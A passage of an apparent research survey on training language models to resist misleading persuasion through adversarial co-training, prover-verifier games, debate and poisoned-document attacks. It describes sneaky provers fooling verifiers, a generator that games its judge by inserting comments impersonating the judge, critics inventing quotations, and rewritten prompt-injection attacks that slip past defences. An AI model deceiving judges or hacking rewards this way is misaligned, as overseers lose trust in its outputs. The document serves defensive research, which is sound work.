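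Wen and colleagues discourage blanket refusal by rewarding it less when the request is harmless. A developer could similarly penalize "I am not sure" on questions that the target reliably answers correctly without a persuader present. The target could then fall back on its usual answer to those questions and say "I am not sure" to the others. This covers most questions, provided that the target can distinguish the two kinds even after reading a persuader's message. It doesn't cover questions that the target answers incorrectly with high confidence, where only a good correction can help.

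### When one side wins completely

If the persuader always succeeds or always fails, every group is a dead group and neither model learns. A money game shows how quickly one side can get ahead. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) had one model try to raise money from another, which held 100 dollars and tried to keep it. In a follow-up, *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model for each role to imitate successful players. The table gives the percentage of the money that changed hands.

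| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained asker | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Trained asker | 99.0 | 2.1 |

If Sadab and colleagues had gone on to train the asker against the new holder by reinforcement learning, the asker would have had almost no successes to learn from. The holder had been trained to imitate 842 turns from games in which the asker got nothing, and it kept the full sum in 98 percent of its own games. The holder can win every game by always refusing to give money, and a target can win in the same way if it is rewarded only for resisting.

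When results level off, it can be hard to tell whether the attacker and defender have reached an equilibrium or one completely dominates the other. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved at first, the defender caught up, and then the results levelled off. Wen and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, but the results would also level off if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks. Other automated attacks still worked on the finished defender, so the attacker had probably stopped finding weaknesses while many remained.

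The range of attacks the attacker tries also depends on its warm-up. Wen and colleagues report that it produced new combinations, such as role play with a translation into French, but both techniques were in its warm-up data. They acknowledge that the attacker's exploration is very sensitive to this stage. A persuader that has only seen invented citations and appeals to authority may likewise never try a calculation with one false step, and the target will appear fully trained once it can handle the first two.

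A developer can keep the persuader and target more evenly matched by giving the stronger side fewer updates, by choosing questions on which the persuader wins only some of the time, or by rewarding the persuader for moving the target partway toward its position.

### Forgetting and cycling

A target can also lose resistance it learned earlier. When the persuader stops inventing citations because they no longer work, the target no longer trains against them, and later updates may weaken its resistance to them. Testing each new target against all earlier persuaders would reveal this. Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test with their attackers, though their algorithm trains the defender only against the current attacker.

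Forgetting can turn into a cycle. Suppose the persuader has two styles, invented citations and faulty calculations, and the target can guard against only one at a time. A message succeeds 80 percent of the time if the target is not guarding against its style and 20 percent of the time if it is.

| | Target guards against citations | Target guards against calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader uses citations | 0.2 | 0.8 |
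| Persuader uses calculations | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The persuader begins with citations. The target learns to guard against them, and the persuader's success rate falls to 0.2. The persuader then switches to calculations, and the rate rises to 0.8. The target learns to guard against calculations instead, the persuader returns to citations, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. No cell of the table is stable, because one side can always do better by switching. The measured result also depends on when training stops. If it stops after the target's turn, the target looks strong at 0.2, but one more persuader turn would raise the rate to 0.8.

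An even mix breaks the cycle. If the target guards against citations with probability $g$, then citations succeed at a rate of

$$0.2g + 0.8(1-g) = 0.8 - 0.6g,$$

and calculations at a rate of $0.2 + 0.6g$. These are equal when $g$ is one half, and both are then 0.5, so the persuader gains nothing by switching. The same calculation for the persuader shows that it should use each style half the time. The target's worst case improves from 0.8 to 0.5.

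Training the target against a pool of past persuaders comes close to this mix, which alternating best responses never produce. The developer saves a copy of the persuader after each of its turns and trains the target against copies drawn at random from the pool. At first the pool contains only a persuader that uses citations, so the target guards against those. The next persuader uses calculations. With one of each in the pool, guarding against either works equally well. If the target keeps guarding against citations, the following persuader will use calculations again. Two thirds of the pool then uses calculations, and guarding against them lowers the average success rate from 0.6 to 0.4, so the target switches. The next persuader returns to citations, which makes the pool even again. Game theorists call a closely related procedure fictitious play.

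The worst case of 0.5 applies to the successive targets taken together. The last target still guards against only one style, so a new persuader could beat it 80 percent of the time. The pool also helps because real targets can learn to guard against more than one style. When the pool is split evenly between the two styles, switching the guard from one to the other gains nothing, so the target can improve only by learning to handle both, which would reduce the persuader's success rate to 0.2 for each.

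How often the target faces old persuaders affects which styles it learns to guard against. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent and a simulated customer together, using a pool of earlier versions. The two current versions faced each other in 70 percent of training iterations, the sales agent faced an earlier customer in 20 percent, and the customer faced an earlier sales agent in 10 percent. If a target met old persuaders 20 percent of the time, and half of those used the current persuader's style, 90 percent of its practice would be against that style. In the example above, it would still do best to guard against that style alone. A larger share of old persuaders would make the mix more even but leave less practice against new tricks.

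### One model or two

A single model could play both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, an earlier safety method. This takes less memory, and knowing how to build a misleading argument might help a model recognize one. But the same weights would have to learn both to mislead and to resist being misled, and Wen and colleagues argue that the updates for these two goals conflict. In their tests, Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender let through 25.5 percent of WildGuardTest attacks, compared with 2.3 percent for their own defender. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate models, because their method also includes the attacker's warm-up.

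Sakhawat and Sadab tested whether models that are good at persuading are also good at resisting persuasion, as they should be if the two were one skill. Across eight models and 280 games, the correlation between the two abilities was weakly positive, at 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading but fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting but fifth at persuading. With only eight models, the correlation was not statistically significant ($p = 0.42$), and the result is compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

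Other comparisons don't show a clear positive relationship either. Sadab and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between win rates in the two roles across fifteen agents and 1,049 games, which was also not significant. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for changes in belief. The most persuasive models, Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3, were among the easiest to persuade, while DeepSeek-R1 resisted persuasion but was only a middling persuader.

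These correlations compare finished models. They suggest that a developer can't assume a model with one ability will also have the other, but they don't show what happens when one model is trained for both. Sadab and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader. When the model then held the money, it gave away 83.5 percent of it, up from 12.4 percent. The change appeared in the first turn, where its probability of giving something rose from 14 to 71 percent. The training data contained no instructions to be generous, but it also contained almost no examples of refusing.

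A model trained in both roles would see such examples, so the damage might be smaller. The evidence is also limited because Sadab and colleagues ran the original model through an online service but ran the fine-tuned one in compressed form on their own machines, and because the game is about money. Even so, the size of the change is a good reason to keep the persuader separate from the target. Keeping them separate also lets the developer release the target and keep the persuader private.

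### Co-training in persuasive dialogue

Wang and colleagues come closest to a loop in which two models learn from persuasive conversations, but their aim was to improve the persuader. One model plays a sales agent who phones a customer about buying a car and tries to get permission to follow up on WeChat, a messaging app. The other plays the customer. Both learn from the same conversations, but each has its own weights and reward. The sales agent's reward depends mainly on the outcome. The customer is rewarded for behaving realistically and deciding rationally, not for resistance itself.

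Training the sales agent and the customer together was meant to keep the agent from learning the quirks of one fixed customer and then doing badly with others. After training, the agent had three conversations with each of 500 new customer profiles. The co-trained agent, a Qwen-3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, won permission at least once for 89.6 percent of the profiles, compared with 84.6 percent for the best agent trained against a fixed customer and 64.2 percent for one trained against three fixed customers. The sales agent updated twice as often as the customer and with a learning rate ten times as high, which kept the customer from changing too quickly.

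With a 4-billion-parameter model, co-training raised success from 4.8 percent before reinforcement learning to 53.4 percent, but the sales agent's hallucination rate rose from 10.3 to 28.6 percent. The larger agent's hallucination rate ended at 8.5 percent. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the customer became harder to persuade. For belief training, the experiment mainly suggests that a persuader becomes a more versatile opponent when it learns alongside its listener. To train a target this way, a developer would have to replace the customer's reward with one for ending on the correct answer.

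In a second test, two agents divided a set of books, hats and balls, each knowing only what the items were worth to itself. Each earned the value of its share if they reached a deal and nothing if they didn't. The better co-trained agent reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98.4 percent of games, compared with 86.4 percent for an agent that had trained against that model. When each agent played a copy of itself, agreement fell to 71.9 percent for the co-trained agent and 46.2 percent for the other. Co-training reduced the dependence on a familiar partner but did not remove it. Because both sides gain from a deal, this contest is less adversarial than one in which the persuader wins only when the target ends up wrong.

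GAIA, a 2025 system, is also meant to train persuasive agents. Sakhawat and Sadab describe it as optimizing toward a Nash equilibrium.

### Training both sides on factual answers

We found no published training loop that uses arguments over factual answers to train both a persuader and a target, though work on sycophancy or on debaters and judges may contain one. Prover-verifier games are closely related. Most persuasion experiments have trained only one side. For example, Ju et al. and Wei et al. trained the persuader, and Kanaan et al. trained the target.

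The closest example of training both models in turn uses false documents instead of arguments. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to answer questions using retrieved documents, as a chatbot with a search tool does. The target was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. The attacker, a Mistral model of the same size, read each question and a genuine document, then wrote a similar document containing false information. The target then had to answer from a shuffled list of genuine and false documents.

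The attacker's reward is the target's *perplexity* on the correct answer after reading the false document. With $a$ as the correct answer, $T$ as its length in tokens and $d'$ as the false document, this is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, q,\, d')\Big).$$

The attacker's score is high when the target assigns a low probability to the correct answer, so the attacker can learn even from documents that leave the target's final answer unchanged. Zhu and colleagues paired the most and least damaging documents for each question and trained the attacker on these pairs with preference optimization.

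The target's loss has two parts. One rewards the correct answer when false documents are present. The other, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes any difference between the target's probabilities with and without the false documents. In each round, the attacker trains before the target. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when half the documents are false. Another model, Mixtral-8×7B, wrote the false documents for most of these tests. None of the training questions came from PopQA.

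| Rounds of adversarial training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.26 | 57.81 | 44.93 | 34.09 |
| 1 | 49.53 | 57.83 | 46.51 | 42.06 |
| 2 | 54.21 | 59.77 | 47.28 | 37.62 |
| 3 | 53.74 | 58.15 | 47.35 | 40.15 |

The target improved on all four sets, at best by about eight points on Natural Questions and PopQA and by about two on the others. Most of the gain came within two rounds, and accuracy on PopQA peaked after the first, so more rounds are not always better. It is unclear from these figures whether forgetting, cycling or chance caused the changes between rounds. The results also depended on the weight $\alpha$. Training helped when $\alpha$ was 0.2, the setting used in the table, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell in every round when it was 0.5, ending at 41.70 percent.

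This evidence concerns factual answers, and the target learned to withstand documents written to mislead it, but it never stated an answer and then defended it. It also had the genuine documents, so it could succeed by identifying the trustworthy source, whereas a target in an argument may have only its memory. However, a target that ignored everything it read would have lost the help of the genuine documents.

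The gains may also be smaller with newer models. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training models to cope with unhelpful documents. Averaged over four question sets, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 11.1 points with Llama-2-7B to 7.8 with Llama-3-8B. The newer model answered 48.3 percent of questions correctly after training on randomly chosen documents, compared with 46.9 and 44.3 percent after training with two specialized adversarial methods. Ding and colleagues did not test Zhu and colleagues' loop, and their documents were mostly irrelevant, not written to deceive. A stronger model may learn to ignore irrelevant documents without special training but still be misled by deceptive ones.

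## Verifiers and judges trained or tested against a deceiver

Of the methods tested so far, prover-verifier games are the most similar to training a target against a persuader. The *verifier* is a model that judges whether a proposed answer is right. The *prover* writes what the verifier reads, and it may be arguing for a wrong answer. Both models learn, so the verifier has to withstand a deceiver that adapts to it. The evidence comes from mathematics and small artificial tasks. The verifier also doesn't start with an answer of its own that the prover could talk it out of.

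Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier has to say whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates and always wants the answer "yes". The verifier learned to look at the patch of the image at those coordinates and to say yes only if it finds the plus there. The two losses are

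$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, z)\big], \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z$ the prover's message, $y$ the correct answer and $p$ the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. When the correct answer is yes, the players have the same goal. When it is no, they are opponents.

A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. Checking the coordinates achieves both. For a target in conversation, completeness corresponds to accepting corrective persuasion, and soundness to withstanding misleading persuasion. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless, like a target that never changes an answer. Verifiers that Anil and colleagues trained alongside fully cooperative provers had the opposite problem and were easy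 to deceive afterwards.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Anil and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on which player settles on a strategy first. A strategy is a general rule that a player follows on every problem, such as "check the patch at the coordinates". The prover always speaks first, regardless of who settles on a strategy first.

Suppose the prover settles first, the verifier then finds the best way to read its messages, and half of the correct answers are "yes". If the messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than to give "yes" a probability of 50 percent every time, and the prover's loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Now suppose the messages are informative enough for the verifier to give "yes" 90 percent when it is correct and 10 percent when it isn't. The prover's average loss becomes

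$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1\big) \approx 1.20.$$

The prover does better by sending noise, and the verifier has to guess. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of filling the media with so much rubbish that people cannot tell what is true.

If the verifier commits to checking the coordinates before the prover chooses its strategy, the prover gains nothing by sending noise. It can get a "yes" only by pointing to a real plus sign, so it does this whenever there is one. When the verifier chooses first, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that the verifier also chooses before it sees the particular problem. (Otherwise it can settle on the right answer to that problem and ignore the prover.) If both players choose at the same time, these protocols are still equilibria, but so is one in which the verifier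 ignores every message, because neither player can start a useful protocol alone.

In the min-max formula for training against a persuader, the persuader searches only after the target's weights are fixed, which is the favourable order. Actual training only approximates this. Roughly, the model that learns more slowly acts as if its weights were fixed first, because its opponent has time to adapt to it. This is a reason to let the persuader adapt fully between updates to the target.

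Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theorem depends on restrictions, including that the prover sends only one message and always sends the same one for the same problem. When they relaxed the restrictions, they found a case in which a valid protocol exists, but reaching the verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one.

A single message also limits what a verifier can check. In theory, one message is enough for problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Several rounds of questions and answers extend this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, which researchers believe is much larger. This is a reason for a target to question the persuader before deciding.

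The guarantees also concern the worst case, whereas training usually lowers an average. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a verifier with low average loss can be right on most new problems while a prover still fools it on some. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore separates guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover from those that limit only average error over a set of tasks.

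### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to large language models. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. They mainly wanted to know whether people could follow the prover's solutions, but the method also trains a verifier against a deceiver.

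One model plays two kinds of prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that it accepts. In the theoretical version, the verifier maximizes

$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,l(v(x,h),\, c(x,h)) + l(v(x,s),\, c(x,s))\,\big],$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem $x$. The verifier's score $v$ lies between 0 and 1, $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $l$ is a loss that is zero only when the score equals $c$. The verifier gains nothing by being generally suspicious, because half of the solutions come from a prover that is trying to be right.

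The prover's reward $r(v, q)$ depends on the verifier's score $v$ and on $q$, which is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. Any solution that suits the role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that do, a higher score must earn more.

Kirchner and colleagues found that a less strict rule worked better in practice. They calculated each solution's relative score by subtracting the average score of its group. A solution at or below the average received −1. A solution above the average received its relative score as a reward if it suited the role and as a penalty if it didn't. A convincing solution of the wrong kind, with a relative score of 0.3, would therefore receive −0.3, which is better than the −1 for an unconvincing solution of the right kind.

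The stricter rule gave the prover its score only if the solution suited its role, and −2 otherwise. The sneaky prover then did not consistently take longer to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct. A target could learn the same shortcut. Having one model write both the misleading and the corrective messages may not prevent this, because a single model played both roles here and its reward still seems to have made the styles diverge.

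Each round began with a new verifier, trained from the same starting weights on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then restarted from its original weights and trained until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the helpful ones. Because every verifier trained on the whole pool, later ones could not lose the ability to detect earlier tricks, which can happen when a target is trained continuously.

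### What the verifier gained and what clarity cost

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each needed to find solutions that fooled the verifier. The number of steps rose over five rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against one pretrained with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. This test gives stronger evidence than one on stored solutions, because each attacker adapted to the verifier it faced. However, it measures how much effort an attack takes, and an attacker with more steps or a different method might still have succeeded.

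Training depended on the relative size of the two models. It went similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and led to weak provers. One as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. If the first explanation is right, it is a concern for training target models against persuaders, since experiments on persuasion often pair models of similar size.

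Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one small flaw, such as a wrong translation of a sentence into an equation. People given 45 seconds per solution also became worse at spotting the errors, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws. The change is encouraging for belief training because the model writing the sneaky solutions had to become subtler as its opponent improved, whereas persuaders that learn alone tend to settle on inventing citations.

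The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. But it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the answer right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. The prover trained only for correctness wrote long solutions that eventually became unintelligible.

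Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by dividing the work. They first trained a *solver* only to get answers right and then froze it. A faithful *translator* rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. Its prompt includes the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. In theory, the faithful translator should make even a wrong solver answer as convincing as possible, but in practice Kim and Lee penalized it for making wrong answers convincing.

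The solver and translators were Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Correct answers, percent |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so accuracy hardly fell. The design nearly guarantees this, because copying an answer is easy. There is little evidence that the translated solutions are easier to check. They became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of its low score. The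 verifier seemed to become more robust, since the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool it in the second round than in the first.

The tax matters less for training a target than for training a useful prover, because a persuader doesn't have to be good at solving problems. A developer who knows the correct answer can give it to the persuader, as Kim and Lee did. The division of work could still help with corrective persuasion, where the developer wants true answers with arguments that the target can check.

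### Debate with a judge that does not learn

In debate, two models argue before a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the judge alone. They hoped that each debater would expose its opponent's errors, so that honest answers would win.

Most debate training updates only the debaters, so it does not train a target against a persuader. The judge's weights stay fixed and its own resistance to a bad argument does not change, but it can become more accurate because better debaters give it better information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports such a gain. The trained debater beat its earlier version, which had only been fine-tuned, 82.5 percent of the time and used more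 evidence from the text under discussion.

The result of such training therefore depends heavily on the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe that most theoretical work covers debate with a known judge and largely leaves out what the models learn from it. They show that a few wrong verdicts can cause large errors in learning, and that an adversarial debate isn't always the best way to learn from a judge.

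Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested how reliable a fixed judge remains while debaters train against it. In August 2026, the team trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether a solution's final answer was correct. The correct answers were not shown to the judge or used in the debaters' reward.

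In the simplest of three arrangements, a generator writes a solution and the judge decides whether it is correct. In the second, a critic argues that the solution is wrong before the judge decides. The third adds a rebuttal by the generator. The generator and critic share one set of weights. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of eight independent verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives $1-r$.

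Kenton and colleagues measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Accuracy would be misleading because, if 75 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75 percent of the time without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The generator's reward rose while its answers became less accurate. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the generator kept its peak accuracy.

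The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic recovered about 45 percent of the difference. The stability matters more in practice, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Its correlation with the truth held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the generator replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations.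 When there was no rebuttal, the critic easily swayed the weakened judge.

The critic's success also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a concurrent project in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In their own runs, an instruction to confirm correct solutions made no difference because the reward for winning overrode it.

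In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting or attacking the solution, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead trained it to classify solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so the difficulty lay in getting the judge to agree. This suggests that a corrective persuader may be slow to train even when it can tell which answer is right.

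None of this makes the judge itself harder to deceive. If the critic is removed after training, the judge has the same weaknesses as before. The generator is closer to being a target of persuasion, because the critic argues against an answer it has given. But in its rebuttal, the generator earns reward only by defending that answer, even if the critic is right, like a target rewarded only for resisting persuasion.

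A critic can also help a judge without any training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairings of models on programming and visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and did not help in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

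### Judges that do learn

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is an early exception to keeping the judge fixed. It describes a judge trained extensively on debates about questions with known answers, with a fixed population of debaters. According to Kirchner and colleagues, this project made the debaters more convincing and the judge more accurate.

The listener can also be a reward model, which scores another model's replies during training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models to withstand attacks, then used them to train chat models. A judge preferred these chat models to ones trained with an ordinary reward model, and the preferred models had also drifted less from their starting point. This suggests that the hardened reward models were more difficult to exploit, although more adversarial training brought no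 significant further gain. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model frozen and trains a separate "Auditor" to recognize replies that exploit it, while a "Hacker" learns to write them. A developer could similarly add a trained detector alongside a target model without changing the target.

A more ambitious design, *prover-estimator debate*, trains the listener, called the estimator, to judge how likely each part of an argument is to be true. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed it in 2025 to counter *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a claim into many parts and hides the flaw in one that nobody can easily check. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, the estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover picks the one on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken.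 The process repeats until a reliable oracle can check what remains. If the design's assumptions hold, honest provers gain on average and dishonest ones lose.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both players with small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters. The questions came from a reading test with passages of several thousand words, and stronger commercial models served as the oracle. The estimator learned at every step to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's verdicts. Its loss for a subclaim was the Brier score,

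$$(y - p)^2,$$

where $p$ is its probability and $y$ is 1 if the oracle judged the subclaim true and 0 if not. The prover learned by reinforcement learning at every fifth step. Each of the theory's main assumptions failed.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without consistent improvement, and its accuracy stayed near 60 percent |
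| Subclaims support the claim they came from | They drifted away from it |
| Each player finds its best response | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero |
| The oracle is reliable | Its verdicts were noisy, so rewards had little to do with correctness |

The failures made one another worse. Incoherent subclaims are hard for an oracle to judge, an estimator learns little from a noisy oracle, and a prover can't exploit the estimator's mistakes if the reward is mostly noise. In one debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all near 50 percent even though it was given the passage.

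Guan and Hou write that their results do not refute the framework. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning finds, not simply to small models. The evidence doesn't settle whether they are right about the cause. A run of 100 steps gives the prover only 20 updates, and a prover that barely changes can't show how a skilled deceiver would behave. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, but they are also small, and the debates were shallow. A reward with good properties at equilibrium doesn't help if its signal is too noisy for the models to learn from, so a developer should check the scoring rule and the listener's basic competence before training two models against each other.

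### A listener with an answer of its own

Unlike a verifier, which starts with no opinion about the solution, a target has already answered the question. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges in the target's position. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers did not train the judges or the debaters.

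People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When people heard from a single expert arguing for an assigned answer, their accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). A target facing one persuader likewise has no opponent to point out the persuader's errors, so it has to find them itself.

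The target's own answer is also evidence, which a verifier's training leaves out. Suppose a verifier that learned from equal numbers of sound and unsound messages gives a message for Saturn an 80 percent chance of being right. The message is then four times as likely to appear if Saturn is correct as if it isn't. A target that was 90 percent sure of Jupiter should combine the two:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4 \approx 0.44,$$

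which are the odds of Saturn, or a probability of about 31 percent. It should keep its answer. A target that was only 70 percent sure of Jupiter would arrive at about 63 percent for Saturn and should change. The same message deserves different responses, so a target can't simply adopt the verifier's verdict. The calculation also assumes that the verifier judged the message on its own merits. If it relied on remembering that Jupiter has the shortest day, the target would count the same knowledge twice.

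Much of the training method would carry over, including the balanced examples, the pool of earlier opponents and the tests with new attackers. These require only questions with known answers, which factual questions have.

The main obstacle is that many arguments about facts cannot be checked from their text alone. A mathematical solution contains the steps that make it right or wrong, so a verifier can find the faulty equation. The message about the Geneva Institute for Planetary Rotation contains a name, a year and a result, which a target without a search tool can check only against its memory. Training against sneaky provers should therefore help most with false calculations and faulty reasoning, and least with invented sources. A target could ignore sources it cannot verify, but it would then also reject a user's correct report of a discovery made after its training ended.

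## Whether an adaptive opponent beats fixed data

The case for training against an adapting persuader rests on the testable claim that, for the same training effort, it makes a target more resistant to new arguments than training on a fixed set of arguments does. No published experiment on factual answers appears to have tested this fairly. Experiments on harmful requests, and on hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages, come closer. Their results mostly favour the adaptive opponent, but none of these experiments is a complete test.

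### A fair test

The experimenter trains two copies of the same target, one on a fixed pushback dataset and the other against a persuader that learns. Both copies get the same questions, reward, mix of misleading and corrective messages, and number of training examples.

Training against an adaptive persuader takes more compute than training on the same number of fixed arguments, because the persuader must be trained too. A developer could use that extra compute to generate more fixed arguments. The experimenter should therefore compare the two methods twice, once with the same number of examples and once with the same amount of compute.

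Training a third copy of the target would help explain the result. The experimenter saves every message the persuader wrote during the adaptive run, shuffles them, and trains the third copy on them as a fixed dataset. If this copy does as well as the adaptive one, the benefit came from better arguments, which a developer could collect once and reuse. If it does worse, the benefit came at least partly from aiming each message at the weaknesses the target had at that moment.

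All the copies then face three kinds of opponent.

| Test opponent | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New fixed arguments, from a source that supplied no training messages | How often ordinary misleading arguments work, in a test that others can repeat exactly | Weaknesses that appear only when someone searches for them |
| Unseen persuaders, which answer the target but have trained against other models | Whether resistance extends to other styles and to follow-up arguments | Weaknesses peculiar to this target |
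| A fresh persuader, trained against the finished target | What still works, and how much effort it takes to find | How often real users would send such arguments |

Suppose a target has learned to reject arguments that cite invented institutes but accepts any calculation with more than five steps. A fixed collection may contain few long calculations, so the target may still score well on it. An unseen persuader might send one by chance. A fresh persuader is rewarded whenever it succeeds, so once it has found that long calculations work, it will send little else. The fixed arguments are still useful because a fresh persuader may succeed with an odd phrase that no user would write.

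Each copy needs its own fresh persuader, trained from the same starting weights for the same number of steps. If that persuader never succeeds, the target may be robust, or the persuader may have had too few early successes to learn from, as happened in direct training against GPT-4o-mini. Starting from a persuader already trained on an easier model makes the second explanation less likely.

The fixed arguments should also differ from the training set in more than topic. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks on AI agents so that the harmful instruction looked like part of the agent's normal work, without changing the attacker's goal or the position of the message. The success rate rose from 6.2 to 20.8 percent against one model fine-tuned to resist such attacks, and from 8.3 to 54.2 percent against a system with a separate detector.

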